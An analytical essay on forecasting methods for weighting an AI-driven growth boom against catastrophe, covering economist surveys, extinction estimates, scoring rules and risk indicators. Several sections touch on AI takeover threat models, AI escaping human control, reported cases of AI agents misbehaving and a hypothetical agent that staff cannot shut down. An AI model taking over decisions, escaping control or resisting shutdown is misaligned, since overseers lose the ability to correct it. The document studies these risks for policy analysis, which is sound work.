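The bet works only if the person who expects extinction receives the money first. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that humanity will be gone next year. If that person borrows $10 at no interest, the expected repayment is $5, and borrowing remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100 percent. The bet is an ordinary loan, so a lender who worries about default would charge more for it even if humanity were certain to survive.

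## What do economists and forecasters now expect?

Market prices reflect both hopes of growth and fears of extinction, but researchers can ask people about each separately. So far they have mostly asked different people the two questions, using different dates and definitions, so the answers are hard to combine.

### Growth after rapid AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed five groups about the US economy between October 2025 and February 2026. They used answers from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Respondents took eight hours on average. They began by judging which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030:

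- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It shrinks years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

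On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The rapid scenario comes close to transformative AI. It is defined by what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not by how many people would use it. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay adoption.

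Respondents then forecast growth overall and under each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts of annual GDP growth for 2045–2049. The AI experts are the company and policy groups combined.

| Group | Average chance of rapid scenario | Growth overall | Growth after rapid progress | 10th to 90th percentile after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
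| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The last column is the range that a typical member of each group thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure. Growth at the economists' 3.5 percent would be good by recent standards. It would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than their overall forecast implies, but it is far below the 15 percent growth during the boom in the three-regime model. The AI experts were more divided. At least a quarter of them expected a boom after rapid progress, with growth of 10 percent or more, though the median does not show this.

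The economists most often cited slow adoption as their reason for expecting so little from such powerful machines. One pointed out that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power.

The 3.5 percent figure is a little uncertain. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and weighting the answers to correct for this lowered the median from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. The survey also showed respondents a chart of past growth, which may have kept their forecasts close to past rates.

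Opinions about AI may be changing faster than opinions about growth. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, but expected only slightly more growth under that scenario. Because the two surveys had different respondents, some of the gap may not reflect a change in opinion over time.

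### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Published forecasts vary far more than these medians do. Estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026).

The economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) collects many of these forecasts, including a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could raise US productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. The ten years begin only after businesses have widely adopted the technology, so the forecast has no fixed dates.

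People close to the AI industry often expect much more. Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of *Existential Risk and Growth*, has written that growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. Moll and Imas argued in September 2026 that double-digit growth in advanced economies is very unlikely within 10 to 15 years. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double digit growth*, which appears to summarize their essay, disputes both Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts. It also quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advising people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and equates this with growth of 100 percent a year. At that rate the economy would double every year, whereas doubling once over the decade would take growth of only about 7 percent a year.

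Cunningham thinks forecasters mostly disagree about how good AI will become, and agree about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030, and concluded that economists differ mainly over the economic effects. About four-fifths of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario. Another 16 percent came from disagreement about how much growth a given scenario would bring, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how likely each scenario was.

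That result depends on the expected effects being modest. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a 6.7 percent chance or less, and another quarter 20 percent or more. The median economist expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent adds about 0.13 points to expected growth. If rapid progress instead raised growth from 2.5 to 15 percent, the same disagreement about AI would change expected growth by about 1.7 points. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who forecast explosive growth, few of whom were in the survey.

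The survey shows that many economists would not expect explosive growth even if the technology arrived. The median economist, told to assume rapid AI progress, expected 3.3 percent growth for 2025–2029, far below the 15 percent in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Doubts about the technology can't explain the whole difference, although the two scenarios don't describe exactly the same AI.

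### Could a forecaster describe a boom and then a crash?

Respondents were not asked for the probability of extinction, war or economic collapse. The closest question was whether experts in 2030 would agree that leading AI systems generally do what people ask and avoid obvious harms.

Some economists still raised the possibility of catastrophe when explaining their growth forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that they mentioned existential risk, social collapse and war, particularly after rapid AI progress.

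Forecasters were also told to enter growth of −100 percent at any percentile where human economic activity had ceased. One superforecaster did so at the 10th percentile, giving a 40 percent chance of extinction if anyone develops AGI and a better than even chance that someone will by 2050. An economist who saw at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe also entered −100 percent, and put growth in the best case, "material utopia for all", at 20 percent.

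Another economist wrote that a disaster might destroy most of human civilization and so reduce growth to zero. But zero growth means output stays the same, whereas a disaster on that scale would make growth steeply negative. Even careful respondents seem to have differed in how they expressed catastrophe in terms of GDP.

These fears hardly affect the published results, because a group's median stays the same whether its most pessimistic members enter 0 or −100. When told to assume rapid progress, at least three-quarters of the economists gave a 10th-percentile growth forecast of zero or higher for 2045–2049. Taken literally, this means they saw at most a 10 percent chance in that scenario that the economy would shrink or that humanity would be gone by then. That is a useful upper limit on their estimates of extinction risk if they considered extinction, but many may have been thinking only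 of recessions.

Three percentiles are also too few to show a small risk. A respondent who saw a 1 percent chance of extinction and one who saw a 9 percent chance could both leave it out of all three answers. Respondents who saw a 12 percent chance and a 45 percent chance would both enter −100 at the 10th percentile. The researchers also flagged any growth forecast below −2 percent or above 30 percent as a possible mistake and invited the respondent to reconsider. This is a sensible way to catch typing errors, and respondents could keep their answers, but it also flagged everyone who entered −100 for extinction as instructed.

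The growth questions also covered only 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, so a boom that began in 2031 and ended in a crash in 2043 would fall between them. A boom and a crash within the same five years would partly cancel out. If output grew by 15 percent a year for four years and then halved, annual growth over the five years would average about −2.6 percent, which would look like a long slump. If the economy collapsed in 2040 and survivors were rebuilding it at 5 percent a year by 2045, growth in 2045–2049 would be faster than the median economist expected from rapid AI progress, despite the disaster.

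A respondent who expected a boom to end in extinction could enter fast growth for the early period and −100 percent for the later one. Readers could not tell from those answers how large the boom would get or when it would end.

### The chance of catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophe usually extend to 2100 and don't cover economic growth. The table compares four estimates of the chance that AI causes a disaster by then.

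| Who made the forecast | Date | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | About 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction | 3% |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | About 10% |

The most recent figure comes from Metaculus. Growiec and Prettner report that its users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction from all causes at 5 percent on average, with AI accounting for about 3 of those 5 percentage points. They also quote a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because nobody would be left to lose forecasting points if humanity died out.

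The two figures for 2022 are medians from a tournament on existential risk organized by some of the researchers behind the growth survey. It ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of views then than of views now. Participants argued for months, but the superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates still differed about eightfold.

They also forecast a less extreme outcome, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave this a 2.1 percent chance and the median AI expert 12 percent, roughly four to six times their figures for extinction. Both groups therefore thought an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors. A model whose only catastrophe is extinction would omit most of the risk they forecast.

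Ord's 10 percent estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction, so it should be higher than an extinction forecast from someone with the same beliefs about AI.

Public guesses by well-known individuals about the chance of human extinction from AI range from less than 0.01 percent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to more than 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some guesses are for the chance of extinction this century, and others are for the chance once transformative AI exists. The second kind of guess must be higher for anyone who thinks the technology may never arrive.

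None of these numbers measures the yearly risk of catastrophe during a boom. Spread evenly from 2026 to 2100, a 3 percent risk is about 0.04 percent a year, one-fiftieth of the 2 percent in the three-regime model. But that average covers any years before transformative AI arrives, as well as futures in which it never does, so the yearly risk during a boom could be much higher without contradicting the forecast.

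### Four steps to catastrophe

Growiec and Prettner break the probability of catastrophe into four parts. Transformative AI arrives within some period with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, it may still be impossible to correct when circumstances change, with probability p₄. The total is

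p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

The first product is the chance of a takeover by an AI with bad goals. The second is the chance of a takeover by an AI that begins with good goals but can't revise them. If every probability is one half, the two products are 1/8 and 1/16, which add up to 3/16, or about 19 percent.

Growiec and Prettner call these values "radically agnostic", but one half isn't a neutral choice, because the total depends on the number of steps. If an AI with bad goals also needed the ability to kill everyone, and that too had a probability of one half, the total would fall to 12.5 percent. The formula also assumes that AI poses no existential risk while people remain in charge. That leaves out, for example, a pandemic started by terrorists who used an obedient AI to design the virus.

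They give nine sets of values, most of them chosen to produce totals close to estimates from well-known people or groups. As far as they know, nobody had yet asked experts for the four probabilities, so the values are illustrations, but they are still useful for showing what a single total hides. The table shows all the outcomes for four of the sets.

| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | No transformative AI | People stay in charge | Takeover goes well | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if there is a takeover |
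|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% | 75% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% | 19% |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 80% | 18% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 19% |

The top two rows give almost the same chance of catastrophe but describe very different economies. In one, there is a 50% chance that transformative AI never arrives and growth stays ordinary. In the other, transformative AI is certain to arrive, and people most likely stay in charge of a faster-growing economy.

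The bottom two rows are even more useful for a model with a switch. Their overall chances of catastrophe differ by a factor of 40, and the last row matches the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, but in both rows a takeover has a 19 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. In Growiec and Prettner's account, growth can become explosive only after a takeover, so two people with these beliefs would agree about how dangerous an explosive boom is and disagree about how likely one is. A modeller who used their overall figures as the danger during the boom would wrongly conclude that they disagree about how dangerous it is.

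### Combining forecasts from different surveys

Multiplying the economists' 14 percent chance of rapid AI progress by Metaculus's 3 percent chance of extinction does not give the chance of rapid progress followed by extinction. The 3 percent already accounts for the possibility that powerful AI never arrives, so the result, 0.4 percent, counts that possibility twice.

If AI could cause extinction only after rapid progress, the modeller should find the danger following rapid progress by dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of rapid progress, with both figures taken from the same source. Dividing the Metaculus users' 3 percent chance of extinction by the economists' 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives 21 percent, but Metaculus users think transformative AI is much more likely than that 14 percent. In April 2026 their median date for its arrival was 2032, so they must have thought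 it more likely than not by 2100. On their own figures, the danger after arrival is between 3 and 6 percent, so mixing the two sources makes it at least three times as high.

The dates also differ, since the economists' 14 percent is for AI at the end of 2030, while the extinction forecast covers another seventy years. Some of the 3 percent presumably comes from futures in which AI improves slowly until 2030 and quickly afterwards. Several survey respondents expected this, and one economist argued that very little could be learned about the state of AI in 2050 from its state in 2030.

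Averaging forecasters' probabilities before multiplying them can cause another error, even if everyone answers the same questions. Suppose one forecaster sees a 50 percent chance of a boom and a 40 percent chance that a boom would end in catastrophe, so a 20 percent chance of both. Another sees a 10 percent chance of a boom and a 2 percent chance that it would end in catastrophe, so a 0.2 percent chance of both. The average of their overall forecasts is 10.1 percent. But multiplying their average chance of a boom (30 percent) by their average chance that it ends in catastrophe (21 percent) gives only 6.3 percent. The result is too low because the forecaster who thinks a boom is more likely also thinks it is more likely to end in catastrophe, as we would expect if Jones is right that growth and risk come together.

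The growth forecasts may also already include catastrophe. A respondent who entered −100 percent included extinction in the forecast, while one who ignored extinction was forecasting growth assuming humanity survives. A modeller who multiplies both forecasts by a survival probability counts extinction twice for the first respondent and once for the second.

Finally, a forecast of growth is a poor guide to when AI will become dangerous. Most economists expect a modest boom because they think businesses will take years to adopt AI, but a dangerous system doesn't need wide adoption to do harm. It could escape human control, or help someone build a weapon, while most firms were still deciding how to use it. If the economists are right about adoption, a catastrophe could come before growth has risen much.

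## What forecasting methods would be needed to weight the switch?

Estimates of the probability of a switch from boom to catastrophe have to rely largely on human judgement, because there has been no past AI boom to study and market prices reflect hopes of growth and fears of extinction together. A survey designed for a regime-switching model would ask the same people about both growth and extinction, using the same dates for both and the model's own definitions.

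### Questions that match the model

The model needs estimates of the chance of entering a boom, the yearly risk of collapse during it, how that risk changes with growth and safety effort, and how deep and permanent the collapse would be. The organizers have to define the regimes by measurable criteria before they ask forecasters for these estimates.

The organizers might define a boom as starting once world consumption per person has grown by at least 10 percent a year for two years and has passed its previous peak. The second condition excludes fast recoveries from disasters. They might define a catastrophe as an event that has AI as a direct cause and either kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years or halves consumption per survivor. For extinction, they could borrow the threshold used in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a human population below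 5,000.

Forecasters would then divide 100 percent among the possible histories. The table gives an invented answer.

| What happens by the end of 2050 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither a boom nor a catastrophe | 80% |
| A catastrophe without a boom | 1% |
| A boom without a catastrophe | 15% |
| A boom, then a catastrophe with survivors | 3% |
| A boom, then extinction | 1% |

This forecaster puts the chance of a boom at 19 percent and the chance that one begins and then ends in catastrophe at 4 percent. Dividing 4 by 19 gives a 21 percent chance that a boom would end in catastrophe by 2050. The division is valid because both numbers come from the same person and cover the same years. To get a yearly hazard, the organizers also have to ask how long a boom would last, on average, before it collapsed or 2050 arrived. If the answer is ten years, the hazard is 4 / (19 × 10), or about 2.1 percent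 a year.

A few more questions would supply the rest:

1. What is the chance that a boom begins in each five-year period up to 2050?
2. Suppose a boom began in 2035. What is the chance of a catastrophe within one, five, ten and twenty years?
3. How would the ten-year answer change if growth were 30 percent a year instead of 10? How would it change if AI companies had to spend 30 percent of their computing power on safety research instead of 5?
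4. If a catastrophe happened, what share of humanity would die, how far would consumption per survivor fall, and what is the chance that it would regain its old peak within 25 years?

Answers to the second question can distinguish a continuing danger from a one-off risk. Someone who believes in a constant hazard of 2 percent should answer 2, 10, 18 and 33 percent, while someone who thinks all the danger comes on arrival might answer 15 percent every time.

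The third question needs careful wording because forecasters could confuse a policy's effects with the conditions that prompt it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of face masks. A government is most likely to require masks when a pandemic is severe, so people may expect more deaths in futures with a mask rule even if they think masks save lives. Likewise, governments may demand more safety research only after AI has proved dangerous. Karger and colleagues avoid this confusion by asking forecasters to suppose that a policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same. Forecasters should also consider all four combinations of growth and safety effort, because safety research may matter more in a faster boom.

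The organizers also need a rule for what to do if economic statistics are no longer published. Karger and colleagues report that some respondents to the economists' survey thought US GDP might stop being a relevant measure, or that the United States might no longer exist. Cancelling the question whenever data are missing would be a mistake, because forecasters would then have no reason to think about the worst futures, in which data are most likely to go missing.

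A better rule would use official figures if anyone publishes them within two years. Otherwise, a panel chosen in advance would estimate consumption from whatever evidence remained, such as food, housing and household electricity. A separate question would cover survival, and the growth question would apply only if people survived, so respondents would not have to express human extinction as a growth rate.

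### Forecasts with two humps

A forecaster who expects either a boom or a collapse has a distribution with two humps and little between them. Suppose she sees a 60 percent chance that consumption in 2050 is 1.6 times today's level, a 25 percent chance that it is 20 times today's level, and a 15 percent chance that everyone is dead. Her median is 1.6, which reflects neither extreme. Her average is about 6, which matches none of the outcomes she expects.

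Combining several people's percentiles can remove both humps. The table shows three forecasters' answers for consumption in 2050, as multiples of today's level.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears a collapse | 0 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Hopes for a boom | 1.5 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Expects neither | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Median of the three | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |

The combined forecast is identical to that of the person who expects nothing unusual. Karger and colleagues took the median of each percentile in this way for the main results of their growth survey, which was sensible because it reduces the effect of random errors in individual answers. They also fitted a curve to each person's percentiles and averaged the curves, which preserves more of the disagreement. But they capped growth at 10 percent a year in that calculation, so a 15 percent boom would have been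 counted as 10 percent.

A mixture forecast keeps the humps apart. Forecasters first give each regime a probability, then give percentiles for consumption within it. The chance that people survive and consume no more than c is

w₁F₁(c) + w₂F₂(c) + w₃F₃(c)

where the w's are the probabilities of normal growth, a continuing boom and a collapse with survivors. Each F is the chance that consumption is at most c in that regime. The probability of extinction, w₄, stays separate, and the four probabilities add up to one.

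To combine several people's mixtures, the organizers can average their probabilities for each regime. They should then weight each person's forecast of growth in a boom by the probability that person gave the boom. Suppose one forecaster gives a boom a 50 percent chance and expects 20 percent growth if it happens, while another gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth. Expected growth in a boom is then 18 percent. A simple average would give 14 percent, because it counts both growth forecasts equally, however likely each forecaster thinks a boom is.

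### Nobody collects on extinction

Forecasting contests try to reward honesty with proper scoring rules, which give people the best expected score when they state the probabilities they actually believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

Proper scores stop working if forecasters care more about their score in some outcomes than in others, as Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, explain. Suppose a forecaster's true probability is p, and a score counts w times as much to him if the event happens as it does otherwise. It follows from their analysis that he gets the best expected result by reporting

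wp / (wp + 1 − p)

When w is 1, this equals p. For extinction w is 0, because no forecaster will be around to receive a bad score, so the best report is zero however large p is. The problem is milder for a catastrophe with survivors. If the forecaster has an even chance of dying in it, w is about 0.5, and someone who believes the risk is 10 percent does best to report 5.3 percent.

Forecasts of a boom are probably biased the other way. A question such as "Will a boom begin by 2050?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so impatient forecasters have a reason to overstate the chance. Hoga and Lehmann looked for this bias in about 1,600 questions from Metaculus. Among events that users gave a 25 percent chance, those with a fixed date happened 23.2 percent of the time, while those that could happen at any time before a deadline happened 17.1 percent of the time. The pattern remained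 after they adjusted for differences in topic and compared each forecaster's answers on the two kinds of question.

Alarmists may also benefit from a disaster that leaves survivors. Hoga and Lehmann cite work by Sebastian Lerch and colleagues on the "forecaster's dilemma", in which the public pays attention to forecasts mainly after a crisis, so people who always predict one seem wise. A single survey could therefore overstate the chance of a boom and understate the chance of extinction, while the bias for recoverable disasters could go either way. Announcing all scores on a fixed date would fix the problem of impatience but not the problem of extinction.

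Changing the scoring formula doesn't help with extinction either, though it can help with other rare events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 percent and a forecaster says 0.1 percent. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for this error is less than a hundredth of the penalty for saying 60 percent when the true chance is 50 percent. Under the logarithmic score, it is about two-thirds of the penalty for that same 10-point error. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

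One could instead penalize forecasters more for underestimating the risk of extinction than for overestimating it. Karger and colleagues oppose this because it would encourage exaggeration and damage forecasters' credibility. They would rather collect unbiased probabilities and let policymakers decide how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves. Their approach is better because a modeller can't correct for an exaggeration of unknown size.

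### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organizers divide skilled forecasters into separate teams, and each person predicts the other team's median answer. The organizers can score these predictions within days, even if the question concerns the year 2100.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to answer ten forecasting questions about the end of the month, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19. One group could win prizes for the best Brier scores, another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group only by lottery. On the main measure, the people predicting superforecasters were about as accurate as those predicting events, and both groups beat the control group. On a second measure, which used the whole range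 of each forecast, the people predicting superforecasters were slightly less accurate than those predicting events.

The experiment is better evidence that the method motivates effort than that it would work for forecasts of extinction. Its superforecasters had their own prizes for predicting real events, so the answers that everyone else was trying to match depended on the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this is closer to scoring against a proxy than to two teams predicting each other. In a contest about extinction, neither team's answers would ever be checked against what happened.

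If three forecasters win a prize only when they agree, they could all write zero without much thought and still win. Karger and colleagues argue that this won't happen if everyone knows that at least one forecaster is working hard, because the others will then have to work out what a careful person would say. But their argument assumes that careful people reach the same answer. AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of eight in the 2022 tournament. When groups disagree that much, the organizers' choice of panel largely determines the answer.

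Karger and colleagues also discuss weaknesses that arise when forecasters copy a bias they expect in the other team, withhold private information that the other team lacks, or collude. They suggest large teams as a remedy for private information. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the whole team has only about a 0.5 percent chance of missing it. Larger teams don't help with confidential evidence inside an AI company, which most teams would have no chance of finding.

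Skill at predicting colleagues' views is also weak evidence of being right. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems that might have experiences, compared this skill with people's other answers. Only four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, people who predicted others' views well tended to give lower odds of catastrophe, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They may have had better judgement, or may only have understood a mostly sceptical group.

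A related method asks people to predict what forecasters will say in five years. Today's probability of catastrophe should equal the chance of catastrophe within five years, plus the chance of survival multiplied by the average later forecast. If those are 1, 99 and 5 percent, today's figure should be about 6 percent. The organizers could score the prediction of 5 percent in five years, but a forecaster who ignored the 1 percent chance of catastrophe before then would still never be penalized.

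### Scores on questions with answers

Another approach is to find out who forecasts near-term events well and give those people's views on extinction more weight. The 2022 tournament is the best test so far, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares people's accuracy on those 38 questions with their beliefs about long-run risks, and finds correlations that are all close to zero.

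Superforecasters and experts also had nearly the same average scores. However, both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI did reach that level by then. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress do not show that they are also right about extinction, because someone can be right about the speed of AI and wrong about its danger. The questions about AI progress are also too few, and too closely related, to rank people reliably.

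More formal methods use test questions to set each expert's weight. In the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991, experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each unknown quantity. They do the same for "seed" questions, whose answers the organizers know or soon will. If an expert answers 20 seed questions, about two of the true values should fall outside the 5th to 95th percentile range. If eight do, the expert is overconfident and may get no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight.

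*Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes such methods as standard in high-stakes fields and explores whether language models could stand in for panels of experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of AI models. It found that they gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to bad panel members, though not the best result on every measure. A panel of AI models might be cheap, but models trained on similar text could share the same mistakes about AI.

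Seed questions work best when they resemble the question that matters, but there is no past human extinction to ask about. The organizers could ask about AI test results, pandemics or industrial accidents, but they would have to assume that skill on those questions carries over to forecasting extinction. They should also avoid asking ten versions of one question. An expert who underestimates AI progress will get all ten wrong for the same reason, so the errors are closer to one mistake than ten. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

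Experts may do better with smaller questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate how a given level of AI capability would change each part of a path to harm, while superforecasters question their reasoning. Combining the estimates is then the difficult part. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that a model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent. That would be a bad assumption for a boom and its hazard, because many people who expect faster growth also expect more danger.

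### Conditional trees and early indicators

Conditional trees link the question of extinction to events that people can check much sooner. A forecaster estimates the chance of an early event, then the chance of extinction with and without it. Suppose the early event has a 10 percent chance of happening, and the risk of extinction is 12 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2, or 3 percent. If the event happens, the forecaster already has a revised estimate of 12 percent.

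An event is a useful indicator if the change it would make to people's forecast, weighted by the event's probability, is large. The event above would shift the forecast by 1.8 percentage points on average. An event that would raise the forecast risk to 50 percent but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening would shift it by less than 0.1 points on average.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answers would change their views on extinction. The questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This figure is rough because it comes from only eight people, and it doesn't show whether they would be right to change their views as much as they expected.

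The highest-scoring indicators included:

- AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective.
- AI systems take away people's rights or property on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for more than a year.
- Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, passes a set level.
- Someone shows that it is feasible to make a pathogen able to cause extinction.

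Revenue could help a modeller estimate the chance of entering the boom, while the other indicators are more useful for estimating the hazard. The question about large-scale deaths was the most informative, but its deadline is 2050, and an indicator of that kind may come too late to give much warning. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the extinction question alongside four of the indicators, which may make it possible to check whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would.

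Forecasters could also track how fast AI is improving and how often AI agents misbehave. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* attributes most of the increase to AI's help with the research. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A survey could ask whether research will speed up fourfold by 2028, or whether an AI company will report an agent that its staff couldn't shut down for a week.

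Neither indicator measures the hazard directly, so how much a reading should change a forecast depends on the forecaster's judgement of what it means. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent and then learns that AI research has doubled in speed. If she thinks this news is twice as likely in futures that end badly as in those that don't, her estimate should rise to 5.8 percent. If she thinks it is equally likely in both, her estimate shouldn't change. If she thinks it is half as likely in futures that end badly, perhaps because faster research also produces better safety methods, her estimate should fall to 1.5 percent.

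Incident counts also have problems. Jackson and colleagues warn that companies may report selectively and that it is often unclear how much AI contributed to an incident. More reports could mean more dangerous systems or more careful monitoring. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, so the count may rise even if the systems don't change. A serious incident could also frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the later hazard. Standard Bayesian networks, including simple ones such as conditional trees, have trouble representing feedback loops like this.

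Sceptics and worriers disagree about which indicators matter. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. A tree should therefore include indicators from both groups and show each group's estimates separately.

### From forecasts to a range

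Even a good survey will probably leave wide disagreement about the hazard, so its results should appear as a range. Suppose there is a 14 percent chance of a boom that lasts 20 years unless a catastrophe ends it sooner. The 14 percent, borrowed from the economists' forecast of rapid AI progress, is only an example, since most of them expect no boom even then. With a yearly hazard of m, the chance of a boom followed by catastrophe is

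0.14 × [1 − (1 − m)^20]

| Yearly hazard in the boom | Chance that a boom ends in catastrophe | Chance of a boom, then catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 18% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 64% | 9% |

The last column varies about 32-fold, so a modeller should publish all three rows and say who believes each hazard and why. A single figure of 2.5 percent would look like a finding, even though it comes only from choosing the middle row.

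A modeller who does want an average should take it at the end of the calculation. With equal weight on the three hazards, averaging the last column gives 3.9 percent, while averaging the hazards first and then applying the formula gives 4.7 percent, which is too high. The average hazard also falls as a boom continues safely, from 2.0 percent a year at the start to 1.6 percent after ten years, because survival is evidence against the highest hazard.

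Sometimes a decision doesn't depend on where in the range the true value falls. Suppose a safety programme would cost each person $400 a year for 20 years, or $8,000, whether or not a boom came. If avoiding one death is worth $10 million, the programme pays for itself if it reduces each person's risk of death by at least 0.08 percentage points. This calculation assumes the catastrophe is extinction and ignores discounting and future generations.

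If the programme would halve the hazard, it is worth buying at any hazard above about 0.06 percent a year. All three forecasts in the table are above that, so the government can act without settling the disagreement. If the programme would cut the hazard by only a tenth, the threshold rises to about 0.3 percent, and some forecasts are above it while others are below. The organizers should then try to find out whether the hazard is above or below 0.3 percent, since a more exact estimate wouldn't change the decision. If the programme would cut the hazard by only a hundredth, it isn't worth buying at any hazard, because there is little danger to remove when the hazard is low, and the catastrophe would probably happen anyway when it is high.

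### Choosing without a single weight

When people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on the model that should produce them, decision analysts call this deep uncertainty. They then look for a choice that does tolerably well across the range of plausible probabilities and models. One method compares regrets, meaning how much worse each choice turns out than the best choice would have. The table shows this comparison for the programme that cuts the hazard by a tenth.

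| Yearly hazard | Benefit per person | Regret if the government buys the programme | Regret if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,700 | $5,300 | $0 |
| 1% | $23,400 | $0 | $15,400 |
| 5% | $55,600 | $0 | $47,600 |

Buying the programme limits the largest possible regret to $5,300, compared with $47,600 for doing nothing. This result depends on the highest hazard in the table, and anyone could add a row with an alarming hazard. With that row removed, a government would have to be about 75 percent confident in the lowest hazard to reject the programme. It doesn't need a precise forecast to decide whether it is that confident.

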